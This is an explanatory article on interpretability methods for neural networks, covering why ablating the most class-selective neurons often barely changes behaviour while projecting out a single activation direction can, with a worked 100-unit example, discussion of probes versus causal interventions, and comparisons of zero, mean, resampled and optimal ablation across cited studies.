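# Ablating neurons and ablating directions: why removing the most selective units can leave a model's behaviour unchanged

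## Units, directions and ablation, with a worked example

Ablation means removing part of a trained neural network to find out what the network's behaviour depends on. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses the information that a picture contains a dog. She finds the neurons that respond most strongly to dogs, holds their activity at a fixed value so that it no longer varies with the picture, and measures how much worse the classifier gets. Often it gets hardly any worse, even though those neurons alone could distinguish dogs from other things very well. Yet the same classifier can fail if she leaves every neuron in place and subtracts one pattern of activity spread across many of them.

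The question of how much selective neurons matter came to artificial networks from neuroscience. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) recount in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists long concentrated on cells with a clear preference, such as the cells in visual cortex that Hubel and Wiesel found to respond to edges, partly because recording from neurons was technically difficult. Later studies found that such cells are fairly uncommon, and that cells without a clear preference carry a good deal of task information when many are read together. It is hard to test how much the selective cells matter in a brain, where silencing one chosen neuron is difficult, but easy in an artificial network. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from image classifiers and compared the damage with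 how selectively each neuron had responded to one class of image. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero, at 0.095. In a larger network that classifies small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a language model with 125 million parameters, in which one neuron-like unit separates function words and punctuation from content words such as names. Ablating that unit changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). But subtracting the pattern of activity for the same distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as subtracting a random pattern of equal size. The model is unusual in that its units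 are meant to be easy to interpret, so this ratio may not hold for ordinary language models. Ablating selective neurons can also have a large effect. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling the 1.1% of a language model's neurons most closely tied to grammar changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons.

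### Layers, units and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The list it puts out for a given input is the layer's activity, and each entry in that list is a unit. In a plain network, a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, Morcos and colleagues count the whole grid of responses from one filter, called a feature map, as one unit.

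Language models are mostly transformers, and their neurons sit in feed-forward layers. With x for the vector that enters such a layer, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the output as

h = act(x W₁) W₂

The matrix W₁ turns x into a new list of numbers, and the nonlinear function act turns each number separately into the activation of one neuron. The matrix W₂ then turns the list of activations into a vector of the original length. One can ablate neuron j by setting only the j-th activation to zero before multiplying by W₂. The output is added to the residual stream, the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The coordinates of the residual stream are also units. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, note that some researchers call any such coordinate a neuron, while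 others reserve the word for feed-forward units after the function act.

A layer with 100 units gives 100 numbers for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional activation space, with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a vector of length one that assigns a weight to each unit. To find how far the activity extends along a direction, one multiplies each unit's activity by its weight and adds up the products. A single unit is also a direction, with weight one on its own axis and zero on the other 99. Ablating units therefore removes only directions that run along the axes, whereas a network may represent a concept along any direction between them. The axes of a feed-forward layer are somewhat special because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, but this does not apply to the axes of the residual stream.

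A layer's readout is everything the network computes after that layer. In a classifier or a language model, the readout ends in logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The logit margin is the right answer's logit minus a rival's. It is positive when the model favours the right answer over the rival, and its size is how far it can fall before that preference flips.

### Information present and information used

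Saying that a network "has" some information can mean that the information is present in its activity, or that the network uses it to produce its output. The usual test for presence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from a layer's activity. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four language models that answered medical questions. Each probe computed a weighted sum of one layer's neuron activity at the end of the question and converted it into a probability that the answer would be false. Given one false and one correct answer, the probes assigned the higher probability to the false one between 77% and 86% of the time, depending on the model, which shows that the information was present in the activity.

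The probes' success doesn't show that the models used this information, because a probe's weights are not part of the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction a principle for reasoning about mechanisms in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and they cite a precedent in human vision. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Testing whether a model uses the information requires changing the activity and measuring the effect on the output. When Vankadaru and colleagues intervened on the neurons that best signalled false answers, the output moved by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. They intervened at one layer, and some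 of their test sets held fewer than 50 false answers, so they could have missed a small effect or one that takes several layers to produce.

Finding information in the residual stream is poor evidence that the model is using it at that point. One reason is that layers add to the stream, so what an early layer writes can be readable many layers before a later layer acts on it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the corresponding activity there had no effect on behaviour. Making the same change past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect, and the influence began near layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

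A network can also use activity that a probe decodes poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from the activity at the objects' positions, yet replacing that activity with activity from another run flipped the predicted count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but the replacement had no effect. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove whether the network uses the activity being probed.

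### A layer of 100 units

Some arithmetic on an invented layer shows how its best units can be dispensable when one direction is not. The layer has 100 units and must signal a quantity s that is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The activity of unit i is

xᵢ = gᵢ s + nᵢ

where the gain gᵢ is the strength of the unit's response to s, and nᵢ is noise that follows a bell curve around zero, independently from unit to unit. Five units are highly selective: their gain is 1 and their noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 95 are weakly tuned, with a gain of 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 1.

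The sign of a single selective unit is wrong only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which in practice never happens. A single weakly tuned unit has the right sign 61.8% of the time, not much better than chance.

The readout multiplies each unit by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the sum. Two quantities settle how often that answer is right. One is the signal S, the average of the sum when s = +1:

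S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₁₀₀g₁₀₀

The other is the standard deviation N of the noise in the sum, where each unit adds its squared weight times its noise variance:

N² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + w₁₀₀²σ₁₀₀²

Accuracy is then Φ(S/N), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The signal S represents the average logit margin. With every weight set to 1, the five cases give these results.

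| Removed | Signal S | Noise N | S/N | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5 | 9.75 | 3.44 | 99.97% |
| The five selective units | 28.5 | 9.75 | 2.92 | 99.83% |
| Five random units (average) | 31.8 | 9.50 | 3.35 | 99.96% |
| The direction g | 0 | 2.54 | 0 | 50% |
| A random direction (average) | 33.2 | 9.70 | 3.42 | 99.97% |

In the intact layer, the 5 selective units contribute 5 × 1 = 5 and the 95 weakly tuned units contribute 95 × 0.3 = 28.5, for a total of 33.5. The noise variance is 5 × 0.01 + 95 × 1 = 95.05, so the standard deviation is about 9.75.

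Ablating the five selective units means setting their activity to zero. Setting each unit to its average would have the same effect here, because that average is also zero, but in real networks the choice of replacement value matters. The signal falls from 33.5 to 28.5, and the noise hardly changes because those units contributed almost none of it. Accuracy falls from 99.97% to 99.83%.

The average unit contributes 33.5 / 100 = 0.335 to the signal, so ablating five units drawn at random removes 1.675 on average and leaves about 31.8. It also removes about 5% of the noise variance. In 77% of such draws, all five units are weakly tuned.

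The direction in the fourth row comes from the gains. Write them as one vector, g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3, …, 0.3). Its squared length is 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.09 = 13.55 and its length 3.68, so dividing each entry by 3.68 gives a vector of length one, ĝ. To project the direction out, one computes how far the activity x extends along ĝ and subtracts that much of ĝ:

x′ = x − (x·ĝ)ĝ

The activity is x = s g + n, with n for the noise of all 100 units. The part s g lies wholly along ĝ, so the subtraction deletes it, and what remains is

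x′ = n − (n·ĝ)ĝ

This expression no longer contains s. The weighted sum is now positive as often as negative whatever the value of s, so accuracy is exactly 50%. Changing the weights or using a more elaborate readout would not help, because the remaining activity is independent of s. Projecting out g therefore removes the entire signal by removing one of the layer's 100 dimensions, whereas zeroing the five selective units removes five dimensions and leaves 85% of the signal.

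This is not true of projections in general. Projecting out a random direction u reduces the signal by (w·u)(g·u), which averages one hundredth of the signal, or 0.335, over all possible directions. That leaves a signal of about 33.2, and accuracy is unchanged to two decimal places.

The same subtraction reduced a behaviour in a real language model but did not eliminate it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes subtracting a direction for a kind of response called "derailing" from the residual stream at all 80 layers. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 on the other. Subtracting a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses, respectively.

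The readout uses the five selective units, although the second row of the table may suggest otherwise. They make up 5% of the layer but supply 15% of its signal, and removing them raises the number of errors from about 3 to about 17 in 10,000. The ablation shows that the other 95 units are enough on their own. Each gives only weak evidence, but their noise is independent and largely cancels when they are summed. Adding up 95 units multiplies the signal of one unit by 95 and its noise by only √95, or about 9.7.

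Real neurons can compensate for each other in much the same way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 ways of keeping or removing six neurons tied to the word "an" before a vowel, with nearly every other neuron in their layers switched off. The divergence between the altered model's next-word probabilities and the intact model's was 4.56 with all six removed and 0.06 with all six kept. Keeping only the strongest neuron by far reduced the divergence to 0.68, yet fewer than all five of the others were enough to make up for its removal.

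### Weighting units by their reliability

Equal weights make poor use of the selective units. A readout that used only those five would have a signal of 5 and noise of 0.22, a ratio of 22. Adding the 95 noisy units with equal weight lowers the ratio to 3.44. Training would tend to find better weights. If the noise is independent across units, the best weight for each unit is its gain divided by its noise variance, wᵢ = gᵢ/σᵢ². A selective unit then has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, and a weakly tuned one has a weight of 0.3 / 1 = 0.3.

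The signal becomes

S = 5 × 100 × 1 + 95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 500 + 8.55 = 508.55

and the noise variance happens to be the same number, 5 × 100² × 0.01 + 95 × 0.3² × 1 = 508.55, so that N is 22.55 and S/N is 22.55 as well. The chance of an error is about one in 10¹¹². This readout takes 98.3% of its signal from the five selective units.

Ablating them leaves a signal of 8.55 and a noise variance of 8.55. The signal-to-noise ratio is √8.55 = 2.92, and accuracy is 99.83%, exactly as it was under equal weights. The results match because the surviving 95 units are all alike, and any readout that weights them equally has the same signal-to-noise ratio.

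Accuracy thus drops by less than a fifth of a percentage point when the readout loses 98.3% of its signal. Accuracy depends only on whether the sum falls on the right side of zero, and a sum with 22 standard deviations to spare can shrink a long way before many answers flip. Someone who measured only accuracy would find 99.83% after the ablation in both versions of the layer, and could not tell whether the readout draws 15% of its signal from the selective units or nearly all of it. Measuring the signal distinguishes the two versions. It also distinguishes the selective units from random ones. Under the reliability weights, removing the five selective units lowers the signal by 500, while removing five random units lowers it by 25.4 on average, and by only 0.45 in the 77% of draws that contain no selective unit. Hu and colleagues warn generally that the choice of measurement is part of the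 evidence for any claim about a mechanism, and here that choice determines whether the five units look trivial or dominant.

The closest real counterpart to the invented layer is an experiment by Blicharz and Grunwald. They joined the activity of the 12 layers of BERT, an older language model, into one list of 9,216 coordinates. They then trained a linear probe on that list to tell human writing from machine writing, separately for six text generators. A second probe, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, selected 53 to 92 coordinates as the most useful for each generator. A new probe trained on just the 45 to 62 coordinates selected most consistently for each generator reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the full list. But replacing the 53 to 92 selected coordinates with their average values lowered the full probe's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage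 points for five of the six generators. Doing the same to random sets of the same size lowered its accuracy by 0.00 to 0.02 points.

For the sixth generator, Cohere's, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random sets. Blicharz and Grunwald take this, together with other signs, to mean that the information about Cohere's texts is partly concentrated in the selected coordinates. But the intact probe was also least accurate on Cohere's texts, at 90.5%, and the same loss of signal will reduce accuracy more when the probe's margins are smaller. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation.

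The selected coordinates also affected the probe's output for the other five generators. When Blicharz and Grunwald copied the values of these coordinates from machine-written texts into human-written ones, the probe's classification changed for 1.07% to 8.15% of the texts across all six generators, 10 to 16 times as often as with random coordinates. The experiment locates information in BERT and measures how a probe that the researchers trained for the purpose uses it, but it doesn't show whether BERT's own later layers use that information.

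## Selectivity and importance are different quantities

A unit's selectivity depends only on how active it is on different inputs, so a researcher can measure it by recording that activity, but she has to intervene on the unit to measure its importance. The two measurements can differ widely. In the invented layer of 100 units, the same five selective units supplied 15% of the signal under one set of readout weights and 98.3% under another.

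### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activity over the test images of each class. With H for the highest of these class averages and R for the mean over all the other classes, the index is

selectivity = (H − R) / (H + R)

For a feature map, they first averaged the activity over all positions. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activity for every class, and 1 for a unit active for only one class. It stays within that range because the hidden units in these networks never have negative activity. Neurons in many language models can have negative activity, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

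In a classifier with ten classes, two units might both respond most to dogs. Unit A's activity averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on the other classes, so its selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Unit B's activity averages 9 on dogs and 6 on the other classes, so its index is (9 − 6) / (9 + 6) = 0.2. By this measure unit A is four times as selective. But unit B's average activity is 3 higher on dogs than on the other classes, while unit A's is only 0.8 higher.

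Dividing by H + R removes the scale of the activity, so if every response of unit A were 100 times as large, its index would still be 0.8. Other measures remove the scale differently. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures how neurons in a code-writing model respond to constructs such as the "for" loop. Wilam divides each response by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code, because a raw difference of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and negligible for another. Wilam also keeps the raw difference, because the rescaled figure no longer shows how large the response is.

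The index also gives low scores to units that carry information about several classes. Suppose unit C has activity 1 for five of the ten classes and 0 for the other five. Its highest class average is 1 and the mean over the other nine classes is 4/9, so its index is 0.38. Unit D has activity 1 for a single class and scores 1. If the ten classes are equally likely, unit C always narrows them to five, which is one bit of information. Unit D is inactive nine times out of ten and then rules out only one class, so it provides 0.47 bits on average. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as does *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which used the same index to encourage or discourage selective units during training.

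### Outgoing weights and the size of the activity

The index contains nothing about what the rest of the network does with the unit. In the simplest case, the readout is linear and the logit margin is a weighted sum of the units' activity plus a constant:

m = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ + c

Here vᵢ is unit i's outgoing weight to the right answer minus its outgoing weight to the rival. Replacing the activity xᵢ with a fixed value a changes the margin by

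vᵢ (a − xᵢ)

The effect of an ablation is therefore the outgoing weight times the change in activity. If units A and B both have v = 0.1, setting unit A to zero on an average picture of a dog lowers the margin by 0.09, while setting unit B to zero lowers it by 0.9. Unit A would need ten times the weight to have the same effect as unit B. If unit A's weight were zero, removing it would leave the margin unchanged, no matter how selective it was.

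Much of unit B's activity on dog pictures is also present on other pictures, and zeroing the unit removes that shared part too. Replacing each unit's activity with its average over all ten classes removes only what is specific to dogs. Unit A then falls from 0.9 to 0.18, which lowers the margin by 0.072, and unit B falls from 9 to 6.3, which lowers it by 0.27. Unit B still has the larger effect, even though it is less selective.

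Neither a unit's activity nor its outgoing weights alone are enough to determine its importance. In some networks, units output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Doubling all of one such unit's incoming weights and its bias, and halving its outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. The unit's activity doubles, but its selectivity index and importance stay the same.

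Most of a deep network is not linear, but the same product works as an approximation if the weight is replaced with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a small change in the unit's activity. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activity gives the unit's attribution. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activity times its gradient, with the log-probability of the model's most likely next word as the output. As a check, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores on arithmetic prompts included 60.7% to 93.3% of the arithmetic neurons that earlier researchers had found by a different method.

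This procedure identified the six neurons tied to the word "an" as a group that often ranked highly on the same prompts. Ablating any one of them left most predictions nearly unchanged, as did ablating six random neurons. A high attribution rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron matters by itself. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to one neuron, while ablation can be a large change, and the other five neurons may be enough to preserve the prediction.

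### Selectivity and damage in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested a plain digit classifier with two hidden layers and two convolutional networks, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

In these tests, the rank correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, where many highly selective units had minimal impact, and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues give no coefficient for ImageNet, but ablating highly selective feature maps there did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

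The negative correlation between selectivity and importance needs careful interpretation because both change with depth. Later layers had more selective units, while ablations in early layers did more damage, so pooling the layers could produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The result therefore counts against using selectivity to find important units, but it isn't good evidence that selective units are harmful throughout the network.

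Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information to test whether the index failed because it undervalues units like unit C. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever classes the unit distinguishes. It also predicted damage poorly, although the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network showed some relation. Undervaluing information about several classes is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the index failed.

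Weights may be a better predictor of a feature map's importance. Researchers who shrink networks by deleting feature maps had already found that the summed absolute weights of a map's filter are a good predictor of the damage from deleting it. If selectivity also predicted damage, it should correlate with the summed weights, but the two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the summed weights work because the size of a feature map's activity may determine how much the map matters.

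All of these results measure damage across all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects that selectivity predicts importance better when one measures the damage to individual classes. Removing one unit at a time could also hide the importance of selective units if other units can make up for each loss. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) avoids this problem by removing more and more channels from a fully trained 50-layer network. Removing the most class-selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order.

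A correlation can also be near zero because the importance scores are mostly noise. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of ablating single neurons in a language model with 250,880 of them. The median effect on the loss was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could cause. Scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.059. By the usual formula for unreliable measurements, even a perfect predictor of true importance would correlate with such scores at only about 0.33. The image classifiers of 2018 were far smaller, so their single-unit effects were probably easier to measure. Random noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it would not explain a value of −0.428.

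### Units that are both selective and highly active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activity size together in four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, such as juncos, a kind of bird, they compared each unit's average activity on pictures of that class with its average on other pictures. The difference was the unit's selectivity, and the overall level was its magnitude. They then split each layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, and split each of those into four by magnitude. The 16 resulting groups were the same size, so the groups in a layer served as controls for each other.

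They tested each cell in two ways, for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks. They trained a probe to recognise the class from the activity of the cell's units. They also set all those units to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking.

The probes did best at both ends of the selectivity scale, on units that responded much more to the class than to others and on units that responded much less. But the damage came mostly from removing a single cell, the one that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. Removing it usually did far more harm than removing neighbouring cells. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, though the junco never fell by more than 60. The pattern was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other cells also mattered, including highly active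 but less selective ones in MobileNetV2.

Removing the units that responded much less to the class did not affect the network's ability to recognise it, and the formula vᵢ(a − xᵢ) suggests why. A unit whose activity falls close to zero whenever a junco appears is useful to a probe, because low activity indicates a junco. But setting that unit to zero on a picture of a junco changes very little, because its activity is already almost there. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on pictures of the class being tested. Removing these units might do more harm on pictures of the classes that activate them.

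Their selectivity measure is a raw difference of averages, without the division in the index of Morcos and colleagues. Unit B would rank above unit A on this measure, with a difference of 3 against 0.8, so the selectivity axis partly reflects activity size. Zeroing a highly active unit is also a larger intervention than zeroing a less active one, whatever information the unit carries. The experiment shows that activity size helps predict the damage, but without the outgoing weights it cannot separate how active a unit is from how strongly later layers respond to it.

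### Restoring neurons in a model of radar images

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, compared neurons that respond to speckle with neurons that matter for undoing its effect. Speckle is grainy noise in radar images that arises when echoes from many small scatterers interfere. It multiplies the brightness of each point by a random factor. They studied SARMAE, a vision transformer trained on about a million radar images to fill in hidden parts of an image. It sees 49 of 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. They scored the reconstructed pixels by their correlation with the true scene, which they knew exactly because they generated the scenes themselves.

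To find selective neurons, Singh and Krishna measured the responses of all 36,864 feed-forward neurons in the encoder to 4,200 images, then examined the strong responders more closely. They counted a neuron as speckle-selective if it responded clearly more to speckle than to the most similar other pattern. Of the 38 neurons that passed, 36 still passed when most of the image was hidden. Nearly all of them responded to the lopsided distribution of brightness values that speckle produces, even when the spatial arrangement changed.

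The main experiment restored activity instead of ablating it. Singh and Krishna ran the model on a noisy image but replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with their values from a run on the clean image. They then calculated how much of the lost score came back:

recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

On one set of scenes, for example, the clean score was 0.951, the noisy score was 0.678 and the restored score was 0.801, so restoration recovered 45% of the drop.

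Restoring the 36 selective neurons, which responded most distinctively to the noise, made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% (95% confidence interval −4.9% to −0.1%). Singh and Krishna then ranked neurons in the encoder's first feed-forward layer by attribution, which is the difference between clean and noisy activity multiplied by the gradient of the reconstruction score. Restoring the top 64 neurons (about 2% of the layer), which included none of the 36 selective ones, recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes.

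These two figures do not compare the rankings fairly. The 64 neurons outnumber the selective ones, and all of them are in the layer where restoration works best, compared with only three of the selective neurons. The −2.5% also comes from the scenes that Singh and Krishna used to choose neurons. A follow-up corrected for number and location by excluding the first layer and choosing the same number of neurons with each method. The neurons chosen by attribution then recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity −3.1%, a smaller but still large difference.

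Restoring the 64 neurons might have worked by correcting the selective neurons in later layers. To test this, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 again while holding the selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the gain remained. Holding three control sets, matched for the number of neurons in each layer, changed the gain by less than 2%. The recovery therefore hardly depends on the selective neurons returning to their clean state. They could still contribute to the reconstruction, because holding them at their noisy values stops them from changing but doesn't remove their noisy activity.

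Restoration tests whether correcting a neuron is enough to recover some lost performance, while ablation tests whether the model gets worse without the information in the neuron's activity. A neuron could fail the first test and still matter in the second, for example if it needs other neurons to be correct as well. Singh and Krishna also ablated the 64 neurons by replacing them with their average values on clean images, which lowered the reconstruction score by 0.042. The largest loss among six control sets was 0.0018. They ablated the 38 selective neurons in a different task, in which a probe on the encoder's output classified land cover. Average precision on ordinary images changed by −0.03 points when the neurons were set to zero and by −0.19 when they were set to their averages, and neither change was distinguishable from no effect.

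Neurons that matter for one output need not matter for another. Restoring the 64 neurons gave no clear gain in classifying land cover from noisy images, although restoring the whole first layer recovered 21.9% of the lost precision. Ranking the neurons again by the gradient of the classification loss did not help either. The top 64 in that ranking recovered −0.3%, with an interval from −7.5% to 4.0%. Attribution found useful neurons for reconstruction, but its rankings still needed to be tested by restoring the neurons.

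### Contrary evidence from 28 neurons in a language model

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a large effect from neurons that its authors chose by something close to selectivity. They worked with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 28 layers, and defined a neuron's impact as the absolute value of its activity at the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. They then compared each neuron's average impact on 10,000 items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short story, with its average on 10,000 random inputs. Switching off the 28 neurons with the largest differences lowered the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 60.6% to 42.8%, a fall of 17.8 points. Switching off 28 random neurons, one per layer, cost 0.1 points. (The paper's results table gives the number of neurons as 25.)

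Despite its name, this impact score measures selectivity. It depends only on how strongly a neuron responds to one kind of text compared with another, and includes no gradient or outgoing weight. The result therefore contradicts any general claim that selective neurons are dispensable. Unlike the index of Morcos and colleagues, the score uses the raw difference, which favours neurons whose activity changes by a large amount, as unit B's does.

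Switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact across inputs lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so large activity alone did not produce the effect. A neuron whose activity differs greatly between inputs can help the model tell them apart, while one that is about equally active on every input adds much the same amount to the output each time and so helps little. That would explain why the difference predicted damage and the average did not. But the two sets of neurons may also differ in other ways, including which layers they come from, because the comparison does not hold the layer fixed. Activity tends to vary in size from layer to layer, so a ranking across the whole model can draw most of its neurons from a few layers.

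In larger sets that did cover all layers equally, activity size was a good guide to importance. Switching off the 20 neurons per layer that most often had the highest impact lowered the score by 23.5 points, compared with 0.2 for random ones. In another test, the authors ranked the neurons in each layer by average impact and switched them off in 122 groups. The correlation between a group's impact and the change in loss was 0.71. The failure of the highest-average neurons may therefore be specific to that small set.

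The damage also extended beyond the kind of text used to choose the neurons. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 14.0 points, less than the average fall across the six benchmarks. Accuracy fell most on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 36.3% to 2.0%. TriviaQA requires an exact answer, whereas HellaSwag offers a choice of endings, so a badly damaged model can still score points on HellaSwag by guessing. This pattern suggests that the 28 neurons do something the model needs for most tasks, and that HellaSwag text happens to activate them differently from random text. The two kinds of text may differ in length and format as well as in content.

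### Comparing the parts of a ranking

Singh and Krishna compare ways of ranking neurons more cleanly, because they kept the layer and the number of neurons fixed. They used each of several methods to choose 64 neurons from the first feed-forward layer, then restored each set on the same new scenes.

| Ranking used to choose the 64 neurons | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attribution (change in activity times gradient) | 44.7% |
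| Size of the change in activity between clean and noisy images | 29.1% |
| Size of the activity | 13.4% |
| Estimated size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream | 5.1% |
| Three random sets | 0.2%, 4.6% and 5.1% |

Ranking neurons by the change in their activity worked better than ranking them by the activity itself, which agrees with the result for the 28 neurons. Adding the gradient improved the ranking again. In a second vision model, trained on ordinary photographs, ranking by attribution recovered 18.0% with 32 neurons, while ranking by the change in activity recovered −1.1%, about the same as choosing neurons at random.

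The poor result for additions to the residual stream is consistent with the formula. A neuron's outgoing weights determine how much it adds, but the weight vᵢ is specific to the output being measured. A neuron can add a large vector that later layers hardly use for the reconstruction, and several neurons can add vectors that cancel. The gradient accounts for what later layers do with an addition, which can't be determined from the addition's size.

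Weights can be more informative than activity when they relate to a particular target. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) ranks earlier parts of a language model by their relevance to a chosen later neuron. The score combines how well an earlier part's output aligns with the later neuron's incoming weights and how much the earlier part's activity varies. Alignment alone did nearly as well as the full score in three versions of GPT-2, while variation alone did much worse in every model. The paper suggests that activity varied by similar amounts across the parts of those three models, so the ranking depended mainly on the weights.

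Neurons chosen for their estimated effect can also be specific to one kind of task, unlike the 28 neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Replacing the activity of neurons chosen on one language task with values from an alternative input lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains, such as physical or social reasoning. The paper calls these neurons "task-selective", but it ranks them by their estimated effect on the answer, not by how strongly they respond to the task.

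*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons by their response to the roles words play in a sentence, with more mixed results. Removing the neurons selective for expressions of time, such as "yesterday", lowered the model's score on that role by 2.4% to 4.9%. Removing those for location and manner had almost no effect. But the authors trained the models further between removing the neurons and testing, which could have shifted the lost function to the remaining neurons. The small losses are therefore weak evidence about how much the original models used the removed neurons.

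## How the ablation is done and how its effect is scored

Researchers can ablate the same units in the same model and report very different damage. The result depends on the value that replaces the units' activity, and on whether the researchers measure damage as lost accuracy, a lower logit or something else. Some apparent disagreements about selective units come from these choices.

### Five replacement values

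Ablating a unit means replacing its activity A(x) on input x with another value a, then running the rest of the model as usual. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson compare the common choices of a and add a new one, optimal ablation.

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | How well does the model work if the unit outputs nothing? |
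| Mean | a = average of A(x′) over many inputs x′ | How well does it work if the unit stays at its usual level on every input? |
| Resampled | a = A(x′), for one input x′ drawn at random | How well does it work if the unit's activity comes from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a = A(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x with one relevant detail changed | Does the unit carry the difference between x and the changed copy? |
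| Optimal | a = a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well could the model work without the unit's information about x? |

If the task is to choose between "is" and "are", a counterfactual pair might be "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table".

Suppose a unit has activity 5.1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.9 when it is singular, and the two cases are equally common. Its mean activity is 5, and it varies by 0.1 around that mean. A unit in the next layer receives this activity multiplied by a weight w, so its input normally varies by 0.1w. Zeroing the first unit lowers that input by about 5w, which is fifty times the normal variation. Setting the first unit to its mean leaves the average input unchanged and shifts the input on any one sentence by only 0.1w.

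A shift of that size can destroy information that the first unit never carried. Suppose the next unit adds the first unit's activity A to a signal r from elsewhere in the network, and outputs

y = max(0, A + r − 5)

where r ranges from 0 to 2. While A stays near 5, the output is about equal to r. With A at zero, the sum inside the brackets is at most −3, so the output is zero on every input and the whole of r is lost. With A fixed at 5, the output is exactly r. A researcher who zeroed the first unit might conclude that it carried r, when it only kept the next unit within its working range.

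For a linear readout, one can calculate how much of the damage comes from lost information. Let w be 1, and measure the damage as the average squared change in the next unit's input. With μ for the unit's mean and σ for its standard deviation, replacing its activity with a constant a gives

average of (A(x) − a)² = σ² + (μ − a)²

The term σ², which is 0.01 here, is the error from losing the difference between singular and plural, and it is the same for every constant. The term (μ − a)² depends only on the choice of constant. It is 0 for the mean and 25 for zero ablation, so the total is 0.01 when the unit is set to its mean and 25.01 when it is set to zero.

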